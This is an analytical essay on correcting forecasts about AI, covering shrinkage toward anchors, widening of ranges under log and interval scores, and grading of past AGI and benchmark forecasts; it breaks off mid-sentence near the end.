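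People with high estimates can reply that they don't rely on a single argument. If AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, ruling out one of them doesn't lower the overall risk much. Ord and colleagues similarly allow for multiple safety arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are. Both cases depend on the arguments being independent. If every route to catastrophe requires advanced AI to persistently pursue its own goals, a mistake about that would undermine all of them. The same applies to a sceptic whose reasons for expecting low risk all depend on progress stalling soon.

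Sempere also thinks that unknown factors should pull very high probabilities towards 50%. The formula supports lowering them, but not towards 50% in particular. If the fallback probability is 5%, a forecaster who gives their argument a 40% chance of being right would drop from 99.9% to 43%, below the supposedly neutral 50%.

### Pushing averages outwards

Research on combining forecasts often recommends the opposite of shrinkage. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (2014), Satopää, Jensen and colleagues studied forecasts that 2,365 people made on 166 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2013. The forecasters rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5. Satopää and colleagues then estimated how far each of the five expertise groups was from a well-calibrated forecast that used the crowd's combined knowledge. Every group's probabilities were too close to 50%, so as groups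 they were all underconfident. Those who claimed the most expertise were the least underconfident.

Correcting this made the combined forecasts more accurate. On questions it had not used to estimate the correction, the model had an average Brier score of 0.082, compared with 0.089 for a similar model without the correction and 0.102 for a weighted running average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. But a more flexible version of the model was overconfident on new questions, so a correction that suits past forecasts can go too far on later ones.

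Satopää and colleagues base their explanation partly on work by Jonathan Baron and others, also from 2014. A forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question has no reason to say anything but 50%. A forecaster who knows a little will move part of the way towards the right answer. If most people know only part of what the group knows, their average will be closer to 50% than it should be.

The average of several forecasts can be underconfident even when each forecaster is overconfident. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds of an event. Each should say 75%, but they all say 90%, so their average is 90%. Together, though, the five pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which makes the right answer 99.6%.

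If all five had found the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 75%, and the average of 90% would be too extreme. Kahn's model covers the cases in between. For *N* equally good forecasters with a calibration coefficient *c* and a correlation *r* between their log odds once the outcome is known, the distance of their average from the anchor should be multiplied by:

*N* × *c* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

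The five people doubled the log odds that their evidence supported, so *c* is one half. If the correlation *r* is zero, the multiplier is 2.5, which turns 90% into 99.6%. If *r* is 1, the multiplier is 0.5, which turns 90% into 75%. The multiplier equals 1 when *r* is 0.375, and above that the average should move towards 50%. As the group grows, the multiplier approaches *c*/*r*, so if *r* is above one half, no group of such forecasters, however large, would justify moving their average away from 50%.

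AI risk forecasters probably share much more evidence than five strangers would. The tournament's participants exchanged arguments for months and received a list of earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The 241 language models are an extreme case because they learned from much of the same text. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from only 3.5% to 15.8%, but this agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Researchers can estimate the correct push for geopolitics from questions that have resolved, but they have no resolved cases of human extinction from AI.

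Pushing a forecast outwards also requires an anchor to push it away from. Suppose the 3% from the tournament's AI experts were an average whose distance from the anchor, in log odds, should be doubled. The result is about 0.1% if the anchor is 50%, but about 9% if the anchor is 1%, which would make sense if the experts know of dangers that a naive estimate would miss.

### Giving a range instead

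A forecaster who says "5 to 15%" avoids choosing an anchor, but the range can mean several things, including how far the forecaster expects to move after learning more. Two people can both say 10% even though one expects to stay there and the other sees a one in six chance that next year's research will move them to 50% and a five in six chance that it will move them to 2%. A range would show that the second person's view is much less settled.

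A range can also describe disagreement between people, or only the error in estimating a group's median. A commenter on the tournament was surprised that the upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another explained that the interval was for the median forecast of such a group and didn't reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty. It would have been narrow even if every superforecaster had felt completely unsure, as long as enough of them gave similar answers.

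Some people who give a range make a stronger claim, that no value in it is better supported than the others, and refuse to average the values. This is a coherent way to express ignorance, but it leaves a decision open. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the risk is above 8%. At 10%, a government should buy it. With a range of 5 to 15%, the safeguard is worth buying at some values and not at others, so the government needs a further rule. If it plans for the highest value, it buys the safeguard, and widening the range can only make it buy more safeguards. If it acts only when the safeguard is worth buying at every value, it doesn't buy, and widening the range can only make it buy fewer. The rule therefore determines whether widening leads to more or fewer safeguards, just as the anchor determines whether shrinkage raises or lowers a probability.

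Separate forecasts for different conditions are sometimes more useful than a single range. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Reporting this as "2 to 10%" would hide that the risk depends on the speed of progress, and readers couldn't revise the estimate as they saw how fast AI was improving. A planner still has to decide how likely each scenario is. If these were one person's forecasts and the only two scenarios, even odds would give a risk of 6%, and an 80% chance of slow progress would give 3.6%.

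## What widening costs in accuracy and in differences between forecasters

Widening a forecast that already has the right width makes it worse. If we aren't sure about the width, we need to know whether making the forecast too wide does more harm than leaving it too narrow. Statisticians can measure the harm from each error, but which is greater depends on the rule they use to score forecasts.

### Grading forecasts

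Some grading rules reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and they believe an event has a 30% chance. If they report a probability of *q*, their expected score is 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), which equals 0.7 − 0.4*q*, so they would do best by reporting 0%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule is the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, or of the height of the curve at the outcome if the forecast is a curve. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening and reports a probability of *q* expects a log score of −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 30%.

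Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't expect to improve their score by publishing a wider range than the one they believe. Caution is a reason to widen the range only if they doubt their own spread, and the range they believe should already reflect that doubt.

Becker and colleagues judge their economic forecasts by the principle, which Gneiting and others proposed in 2007, that a forecast should be as sharp as it can be while staying calibrated. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) explains why calibration isn't enough. A weather forecaster who uses only historical averages can be as well calibrated as an ideal computer model that uses today's observations. The model's forecasts are sharper only because it has that extra information.

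Widening a calibrated forecast makes it less sharp and miscalibrated. For example, if we double the width of a calibrated 80% interval on a normal distribution, it will contain the truth about 99% of the time instead of 80%.

### Twice too wide and twice too narrow

Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and a forecaster has the right mean but a spread of *kσ*. If the outcome is *x*, the forecaster's log score is:

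ln(*kσ*√(2π)) + (*x* − *μ*)² / (2*k*²*σ*²)

The average value of (*x* − *μ*)² is *σ*², so the second term averages 1/(2*k*²). A forecaster with the right spread has a *k* of 1 and an average score of ln(*σ*√(2π)) + 1/2. Subtracting this gives the average loss from having the wrong spread:

expected loss = ln *k* + 1/(2*k*²) − 1/2

The term ln *k* is the penalty for spreading the same probability over a larger range. The term 1/(2*k*²) is the penalty for outcomes far out in the forecast's tails, and it grows very quickly as the forecast narrows.

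| Error in the spread | Loss if too wide | Loss if too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.8 | 47 |

A loss of 0.32 means the forecast typically gives the actual outcome 27% less probability than the right curve would, and a loss of 0.81 means 55% less. The asymmetry is small at first but becomes very large as errors grow. The formula also works for lognormal timelines if the outcome is the logarithm of the waiting time.

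This gives forecasters who are unsure of their spread a reason to err on the wide side. Suppose the right spread is equally likely to be half or double the stated one. The best single normal curve has a variance equal to the average of the two possible variances, so its spread is √((0.25 + 4)/2), or about 1.46, times the stated one. Widening by this 46% reduces the average loss from 0.56 to 0.38, even though the stated spread was as likely to be too large as too small. A mixture of the narrow and wide curves would do better still.

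The best stretch is smaller when the possible errors are smaller. Allowing for people who don't mean their ranges literally reduced the laboratory factors to between 1.0 and 1.6. If an AGI forecaster thinks 1.0 and 1.6 are equally likely to be the right factor, the best single stretch is √((1.0² + 1.6²)/2), or about 1.33.

Doubling a forecast's spread needs more justification than widening it slightly. If the forecast is either the right width or half as wide as it should be, doubling the spread improves the expected log score only when the chance that it is too narrow exceeds 28%. If that chance is 10%, widening by a factor of 1.14 gives the best expected score.

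### The asymmetry under other rules

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) compares pairs of forecasts with equal and opposite errors. Suppose the right probability is 90%, and one forecaster says 99% while another says 81%. Both are off by 9 percentage points, but under the log score the bolder forecaster's expected loss is 0.14 higher than if they had said 90%, and the more cautious forecaster's is 0.03 higher. Other proper rules can rank these two errors in the opposite order.

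The two forecasters receive the same penalty under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The bolder forecaster does better under the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecasting software, likewise says that the log score penalizes overconfidence severely, while the Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence about equally.

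Machete concludes that choosing a scoring rule means choosing which kind of error one would rather have. He suggests the log score for forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short of water. For inflation he suggests the spherical score, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could make people rush to the shops.

AGI forecasters usually publish intervals, and a common rule for these is the interval score. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

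interval score = width + 2/(1 − level) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance. For a 95% interval it is forty times. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) points out that the expected score splits in the same way, into the interval's length and the expected penalty. For a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected scores are as follows, and lower is better:

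| Interval | Right width | Doubled | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under this grading method, doubling the width of an 80% interval adds almost twice as much penalty as halving it. The halved interval misses 52% of the time, but many of the misses are small, whereas the doubled interval is penalized for its extra width every time. Halving is the worse mistake only at levels above 90%, so erring on the wide side is safer for 95% intervals but not for 80% intervals.

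A drawback of the interval score, where lower is better, is that the ranking of two AGI timelines can depend on whether we measure time in years or on a log scale. Suppose AGI arrives after 18 months, and compare forecaster A's original 80% interval of 2 to 8 years with the stretched version of 1 to 16 years. In years, the original interval does better, scoring 6 + 10 × 0.5 = 11 against 15. On the log scale, the stretched interval does better, because it scores 2.8 and the original scores 1.4 + 10 × ln(2/1.5) ≈ 4.3.

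*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the log score avoids this kind of contradiction. Changing the scale multiplies the height of every curve at the outcome by the same number, so the difference between two log scores stays the same. A's stretched curve is 1.7 times as high as the original at 18 months on either scale. This is a good reason to prefer the log score, because nobody has settled whether to measure the wait for AGI in years or in ratios. The log score also penalizes a forecast less for being too wide than for being too narrow. But it can only be calculated from a whole curve, and many forecasters publish only two or three percentiles.

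### When the centre is wrong

So far the forecast has had the right centre. Suppose its centre is wrong by *d* standard deviations. The average squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's centre is then (1 + *d*²) times the true variance, so the expected loss becomes:

expected loss = ln *k* + (1 + *d*²)/(2*k*²) − 1/2

Setting the slope to zero gives the best stretch factor:

*k* = √(1 + *d*²)

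If *d* is 2, the loss without correction is 2.0. The best stretch, √5 (about 2.2), reduces the loss to 0.8, and moving the centre to the right place reduces it to zero.

A and B show that stretching a forecast can be a poor substitute for moving its median. B's median of 16 years is 2.56 standard deviations from A's median of 4. If B's forecast is exactly right, A's loss is 3.3. Stretching A's forecast by the best factor, about 2.75, reduces the loss to 1.0 and widens A's interval from 2 to 8 years to about 7 months to 27 years. But A would still give AGI a 68% chance of arriving within 8 years, compared with B's correct 10%. Much of the added width also covers the next few months, where it doesn't improve the forecast.

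Stretching alone is the right response only when the forecaster doesn't know the direction of the error. If a forecaster thinks they are equally likely to be 2 standard deviations too early or too late, they should keep the centre where it is, and the best stretch for a normal curve is √5. Often people know a little about the direction. Suppose a forecaster expects the true centre to be 1 standard deviation later than their own, give or take 1 standard deviation. They should move the centre later by 1 and stretch by √2, for an expected loss of 0.35. If they only stretch, the best factor is √3 and the expected loss is 0.55, compared with 1.0 if they change nothing.

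### Stretching A and B together

Critics say that stretching everyone's forecast makes people who disagree look alike. To measure this, we can use the divergence between two forecasts, which is the average amount by which B's log score would beat A's if B's curve were right. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation *σ*, it is:

divergence = (difference between the centres)² / (2*σ*²)

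A and B's medians are 1.39 apart on the log scale and their standard deviations are 0.54, so the divergence is 3.3. Multiplying both standard deviations by *k* divides the divergence by *k*², so doubling them reduces it to 0.8. Doubling also changes the probabilities they give to AGI within 5 years from 66% and 1.6% to 58% and 14%, which cuts the ratio between them from about 42 to 4.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a real disagreement of about this size. Experts estimated when AI could feasibly automate all tasks or occupations, and the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for this by 2048. If each expert's curve is lognormal, doubling its spread turns 1% into 12% and 60% into 55%, which reduces the ratio between them from 60 to less than 5.

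Widening also makes the outcome less useful for telling forecasters apart. Suppose an observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. If AGI then arrives after 5 years, the observer should be 90% confident in A with the original curves, but only 64% confident with the doubled curves.

But if all forecasters widen their forecasts by the same factor, whoever gave the higher probability of AGI by a given date still gives the higher one, and a reader who knows the factor can undo the widening exactly. The differences between forecasters are permanently lost only if forecasters widen by different amounts without saying so, or if readers take the widened numbers at face value.

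The compression is correct if both curves were half as wide as they should have been, because most of the 42-fold ratio then came from overconfidence. But if A and B knew enough to justify their narrow curves, doubling the spreads hides three quarters of a real divergence.

The size of the disagreement is some evidence of which is true. A calibrated forecaster's squared error should average *σ*². If two such forecasters make unrelated errors, the squared gap between their centres should average 2*σ*², and their divergence should average 1. Shared evidence makes their errors more alike, which lowers that average below 1. A and B's divergence is more than three times what calibrated forecasters should average. Stretching both curves by a factor of 1.8 would reduce it to 1 and the ratio of their five-year probabilities to 5.

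One pair of forecasters isn't enough to establish this, because calibrated forecasters with unrelated errors would be at least this far apart 7% of the time. A large group gives a better test.

### Uncertainty and disagreement on an expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. On many questions the experts gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers, averaged the curves, and split the variance of the averaged curve into uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them. Across all the questions that allowed this, 49% of the variance came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from their disagreement.

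| Forecast | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all questions | 49% | 51% |
| Experts, AI-assisted share of US work hours in 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Experts, driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Experts, AI-discovered share of new drug sales in 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| General public, all questions | 37% | 63% |

In the forecasts of work hours, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Disagreement between the experts accounted for the rest, so its share grew as they forecast further ahead.

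If we doubled every expert's spread, the variance within each expert's forecast would quadruple and the variance between experts would stay the same. Disagreement would fall from 51% to about 21% of the total variance. A reader of the pooled curve would conclude that the experts were mostly uncertain, although they disagreed as much as before.

The panel's figures also allow a rough version of the test applied to A and B. If a large group of forecasters are calibrated and their errors are unrelated, the variance between their forecasts should on average equal the variance within each person's forecast. Shared evidence should reduce the variance between them, so disagreement should account for at most half of the total variance. The experts are almost exactly at this limit, with a split of 51 to 49. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, this implies that their ranges need stretching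 by a factor of about 1.4. For the public, the implied factor is at least 1.3 even if people's errors are unrelated.

The same pattern could arise if people understood the questions differently, which would add disagreement unrelated to overprecision. Murphy and colleagues also warn that the fitted curves rely on an assumption about the tails, because the experts gave no percentiles beyond the 25th and 75th. The split comes from the panel's first three surveys, which mostly asked about quantities such as investment and electricity use. The panel gave AGI timelines in its eighth survey, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

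Murphy and colleagues also couldn't explain the disagreement by the experts' fields. When they compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance. So we can't correct the forecasts by applying one widening factor to economists and another to computer scientists.

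Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different expectations of what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they disagreed about how quickly it would arrive. Two experts could therefore adopt the same broad timeline and still disagree about most of the economic effects.

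### Correcting each forecaster separately

Widening every forecast by the same factor assumes that every forecaster needs the same correction. If only A's spread should be doubled, the five-year probabilities become 58% and 1.6%, and their ratio is still 37. If only B's should be doubled, the probabilities become 66% and 14%, and the ratio is less than 5. An analyst with each forecaster's record can find out which case is closer to the truth.

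For yes-or-no questions, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a calibration coefficient for each forecaster in 1982. This is the *c* in the shrinkage rule for single probabilities. Kahn shows how to calculate it from past forecasts:

*c* = 2*m* / *v*

Here *m* is half the gap between a forecaster's average log odds for events that happened and for events that didn't, and *v* is the variance of their log odds among events with the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster's log odds average +1 for events that happened and −1 for events that didn't, so *m* is 1. If *v* is 2, *c* is 1 and the forecasts need no correction. If *v* is 4, *c* is one half, so the forecaster's log odds are twice as far from the anchor as their knowledge justifies.

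Kahn tested his model on two sets of medical data, with 768 and 345 cases, treating measurements such as blood test results as expert opinions. He estimated the coefficients on half of each set and tested them on the other half.

For date ranges, the equivalent is a personal stretch factor. We divide each past error by the standard deviation the forecaster had stated, square the results, average them and take the square root. A factor estimated from few forecasts will be inaccurate. If the errors are normal and the forecasts have the right centre, this inaccuracy lowers the log score by about 0.06 on average when the factor is estimated from 11 resolved forecasts. Leaving ranges too narrow by a factor of 1.5 lowers the score by 0.22, so the correction is well worth making. With only 5 resolved forecasts, the inaccuracy lowers the score by 0.23, so the correction doesn't help.

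Becker and colleagues found a similar threshold in practice. They set the half-width of each 80% interval to the ninth smallest of the International Monetary Fund's last 11 absolute errors. On their training data, using fewer than 7 past errors did much worse, especially for longer forecasts, while going from 8 to 11 made little difference. The intervals based on 11 errors were close to calibrated from 2013 to 2023.

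Each yes-or-no forecast gives us much less information, so we need longer records. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, developed a method that spreads forecasts out as far as possible while keeping the probability that they are calibrated at or above a level the user chooses. It adjusts the forecasts by multiplying their log odds by one number and adding another.

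Guthrie and Franck tried the method on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for all 868 regular-season games in the 2020–21 National Hockey League season. The forecast chance of a home win ranged from 26% to 78%. These forecasts were well calibrated but slightly too close to 50%. The best-fitting correction multiplied the log odds by 1.40 and widened the range to 18–84%. When Guthrie and Franck required only a 95% probability of calibration, the range grew to 10–91%.

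They also invented a forecaster who knew nothing about hockey and drew probabilities at random from almost the same range, 26% to 77%. The best correction narrowed this forecaster's probabilities to 51–56%, close to the 53% of games that home teams won. Anyone who looked only at the highest and lowest forecasts could have given both forecasters the same correction, but their records showed that the first should be bolder and the invented one should give almost the same probability for every game.

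The 10–91% range is wider than the best estimate of FiveThirtyEight's correct probabilities, though. It comes from multiplying the log odds by 1.96 rather than the best-fitting 1.40, because the user accepts some risk of miscalibration in return for bolder forecasts.

The probability of calibration also means little when the record is short. With the settings that Guthrie and Franck use, a record of *n* forecasts that needs no correction has a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1) of being calibrated, so no record of fewer than 19 forecasts can reach 95%. In their simulations of records of 30 to 5,000 forecasts, the method detected miscalibration better as the records grew. In the short records, forecasters who knew little and stayed close to 50% often looked calibrated when they weren't.

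| Correction | Resolved forecasts used | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, interval width | 11 for each interval | Past errors in growth or inflation forecasts |
| Kahn, calibration coefficients | About 170 and 384 | Cases of liver disease and diabetes data |
| Guthrie and Franck, boldness | 868 | Hockey games |

A long enough record can correct errors in a forecast's centre and shape as well as its width. Graziani and colleagues record the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell, then reweight the next forecast to match. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast. If 30% of A's past outcomes had come later than A's 90th percentile, the method would raise A's probability that AGI takes more than 8 years, which is A's 90th percentile for AGI, from 10% to about 30%. It would raise the early tail only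 if outcomes had also come earlier than expected. The correction improves the expected log score as long as the forecaster keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

That condition can fail even when there is plenty of data. Ray, Brooks and colleagues studied weekly forecasts from many teams for every US state in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022). Some teams went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. Ray and colleagues concluded that an equally weighted median of all the teams' forecasts was a good choice in these conditions, and that giving more weight to particular teams could help when those teams performed consistently well.

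An AGI forecaster can only build a record on questions that resolve much sooner, such as next year's AI test scores or investment in AI. Eleven forecasts might be enough to estimate a stretch factor for next year's test scores. Using the same factor for AGI assumes that the forecaster misjudges a date that may be decades away in the same proportion as a score due in a year.

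## Whether AI forecasts have been too narrow or aimed at the wrong place

A personal stretch factor corrects ranges that are too narrow. But a forecaster whose ranges are the right width but in the wrong place can miss just as often, and needs to move them rather than stretch them. Enough short-term AI forecasts have now resolved for us to check for both problems.

### Two patterns of misses

We can't tell from a forecaster's hit rate alone whether their ranges are too narrow or centred in the wrong place. An 80% interval should leave 10% of outcomes below it and 10% above. Suppose the errors are normally distributed. If a forecaster has the right medians but gives ranges half as wide as they should be, 26% of outcomes fall below the ranges and 26% above. If another forecaster gives ranges of the right width but centres them 1.3 standard deviations too low, about 51% fall above and fewer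 than 1% below. In both cases, the ranges contain the outcome about half the time.

Stretching the second forecaster's ranges by a factor of 1.67 would raise their hit rate to 80%. But in almost every remaining miss, the outcome would still be above the range, and nine outcomes in ten would still be above the median. We have to count how many outcomes fall on each side of the median, including those inside the range, to detect this fault.

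### How wide the ranges have been

At most half of the 90% ranges for programming contests in Nicholas Carlini's survey could turn out right, so the overprecision was clear before anyone knew the answers. The survey had 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including what share of the other contestants the best off-the-shelf AI would beat. Carlini (2025) notes in *AI forecasting retrospective* that anyone could have answered "0 to 100%". Assuming a normal curve, the ranges need to be stretched by a factor of at least 2.4, the factor implied by the middle of the laboratory results.

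The readers' best guesses must have differed by more than their ranges allowed, because a mistake they all shared would have moved every range in the same direction and left the ranges overlapping. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and he sees it both in people who expect AGI soon and in people who dismiss AI as a fad.

Forecasts look better in a survey whose outcomes are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). The other two were about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. People could add an 80% interval to each forecast.

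| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result | Implied stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% | 0.85 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% | 1.2 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% | 0.87 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% | 1.1 |
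| Revenue of the three companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% | 1.6 |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.6% | 73% | 1.2 |

Of the 906 valid intervals, 77% contained the result, close to the 80% that should have. The rate was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for the other two questions. These forecasters did much better than the students and managers in the laboratory studies, whose 90% ranges missed about half the time.

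But a hit rate for one question depends partly on luck. The 149 intervals for RE-Bench were all tested against a single result, which landed almost exactly on the median forecast. Many would have contained it even at half the width. Only a minority of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing the analysis, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.

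The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure. The survey gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly half the gap to actual revenue on a log scale. A reader who saw only the 58% hit rate would have widened the ranges by a factor of 1.6 and left the outdated figure in place.

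### Forecasters who expected too little

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a longer test. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the tournament's organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the probabilities that the two main groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

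| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI did better than expected on all four. If we read each figure as the chance of a result at least that good, or at least that early, three of the four outcomes fell outside the superforecasters' 80% range, all on the same side, but only one fell outside the experts' range.

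If the superforecasters' forecasts are treated as normal distributions, the actual outcomes were 0.8 to 2.0 standard deviations above their medians, with an average of 1.4. If the ranges had only been too narrow, outcomes should have fallen on both sides of the medians. They were all above, which suggests that the medians were too low. For an error of the average size, the best widening would multiply the range by about 1.7, but this would remove less than half of the loss in log score that moving the median would remove.

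The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did. So a general tendency to expect too little of new technology can't explain their AI forecasts.

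Newer forecasts of AI abilities have often been too low as well. In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

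This miss is probably smaller than it looks, because luck could account for part of the jump. A commenter pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. Earlier models had solved 3 between them, though none had solved more than one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least 5 of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the forecast was for the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

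In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AI time horizons, as measured by the AI testing organization METR. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median implied about 1.2 doublings by the end of the year, and the record doubled within three weeks of the survey opening. Their forecast hasn't resolved, but the record can't fall.

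Ajeya Cotra has graded her 2026 forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she chose an easier and a harder milestone in each of five areas, such as video and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of reaching each easier milestone by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. By August 13 she thought AI had reached, or probably reached, three of the easier ones. These included solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI systems earned perfect scores. She counted one harder milestone, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, as achieved in spirit.

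Cotra concludes that AI is reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, but her tally doesn't clearly show this. Her probabilities imply that AI should have reached about 3.7 of the ten milestones by mid-August, if each had a constant chance of being reached from mid-January onwards, and she counts three or four. Her case is stronger if she expected progress to accelerate, because she would then have expected fewer milestones by mid-August. She also judges that AI is well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on track in logistics and video, so her own correction would differ by area.

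### Forecasters who expected too much

AI progress has so far been slower than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario placed the steps from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the pace, those steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

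*AI 2027* got the low grade partly because its starting point was wrong. The AI Futures Project explained that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. So even if AI then improved as much as predicted, it would have ended the year behind the scenario. When *AI 2027* came out, METR had not yet published an experiment in which, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

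The newer *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. If we count from the scenario's publication in April 2025 and ignore any later slowdown, its 2027 events would begin between about March and October of that year. The scenario was therefore too fast, but by less than its authors had thought a few months earlier. Because it describes a single path with no interval, grading it can show that the path was too fast but not whether the authors' ranges were too narrow.

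In one case, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were also too high. For one date covered by Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the community's forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, but the best score was 69.6%. In Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the result was 94.8%, inside a range of 92.9% to 97.2%. But that question stayed open from December 2021 until January 1, 2025, so the final range mostly reflects forecasters' access to the latest results. This was a much easier test than the tournament's, where participants had to commit to their forecasts in 2022.

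On these questions, the panel's experts and the tournament's superforecasters should have set their medians for faster progress in AI's abilities, and *AI 2027* should have set its medians for slower progress. Widening every range by the same factor would correct neither error. Pooling the two sets of forecasts would work better, because their errors partly cancel out.

Some groups' errors are still hard to classify. Respondents to the 2025 survey mostly had short timelines, yet they too underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and OpenAI did raise it. But they overestimated public concern and the SWE-bench score.

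### One surprise or several

Several missed benchmark forecasts may come from one surprise, because a better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's benchmarks may partly measure the same capability. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the record rose from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

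That announcement also changed the direction of the forecasters' errors. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterward. An analyst who graded only the earlier forecasts would have told people to expect higher scores, and grading only the later ones would have led to the opposite advice.

To see how much shared causes matter, suppose that a forecaster's errors on *n* questions have the same variance and that each pair has a correlation of *r*. The average error is then only as informative as the average from this many unrelated questions:

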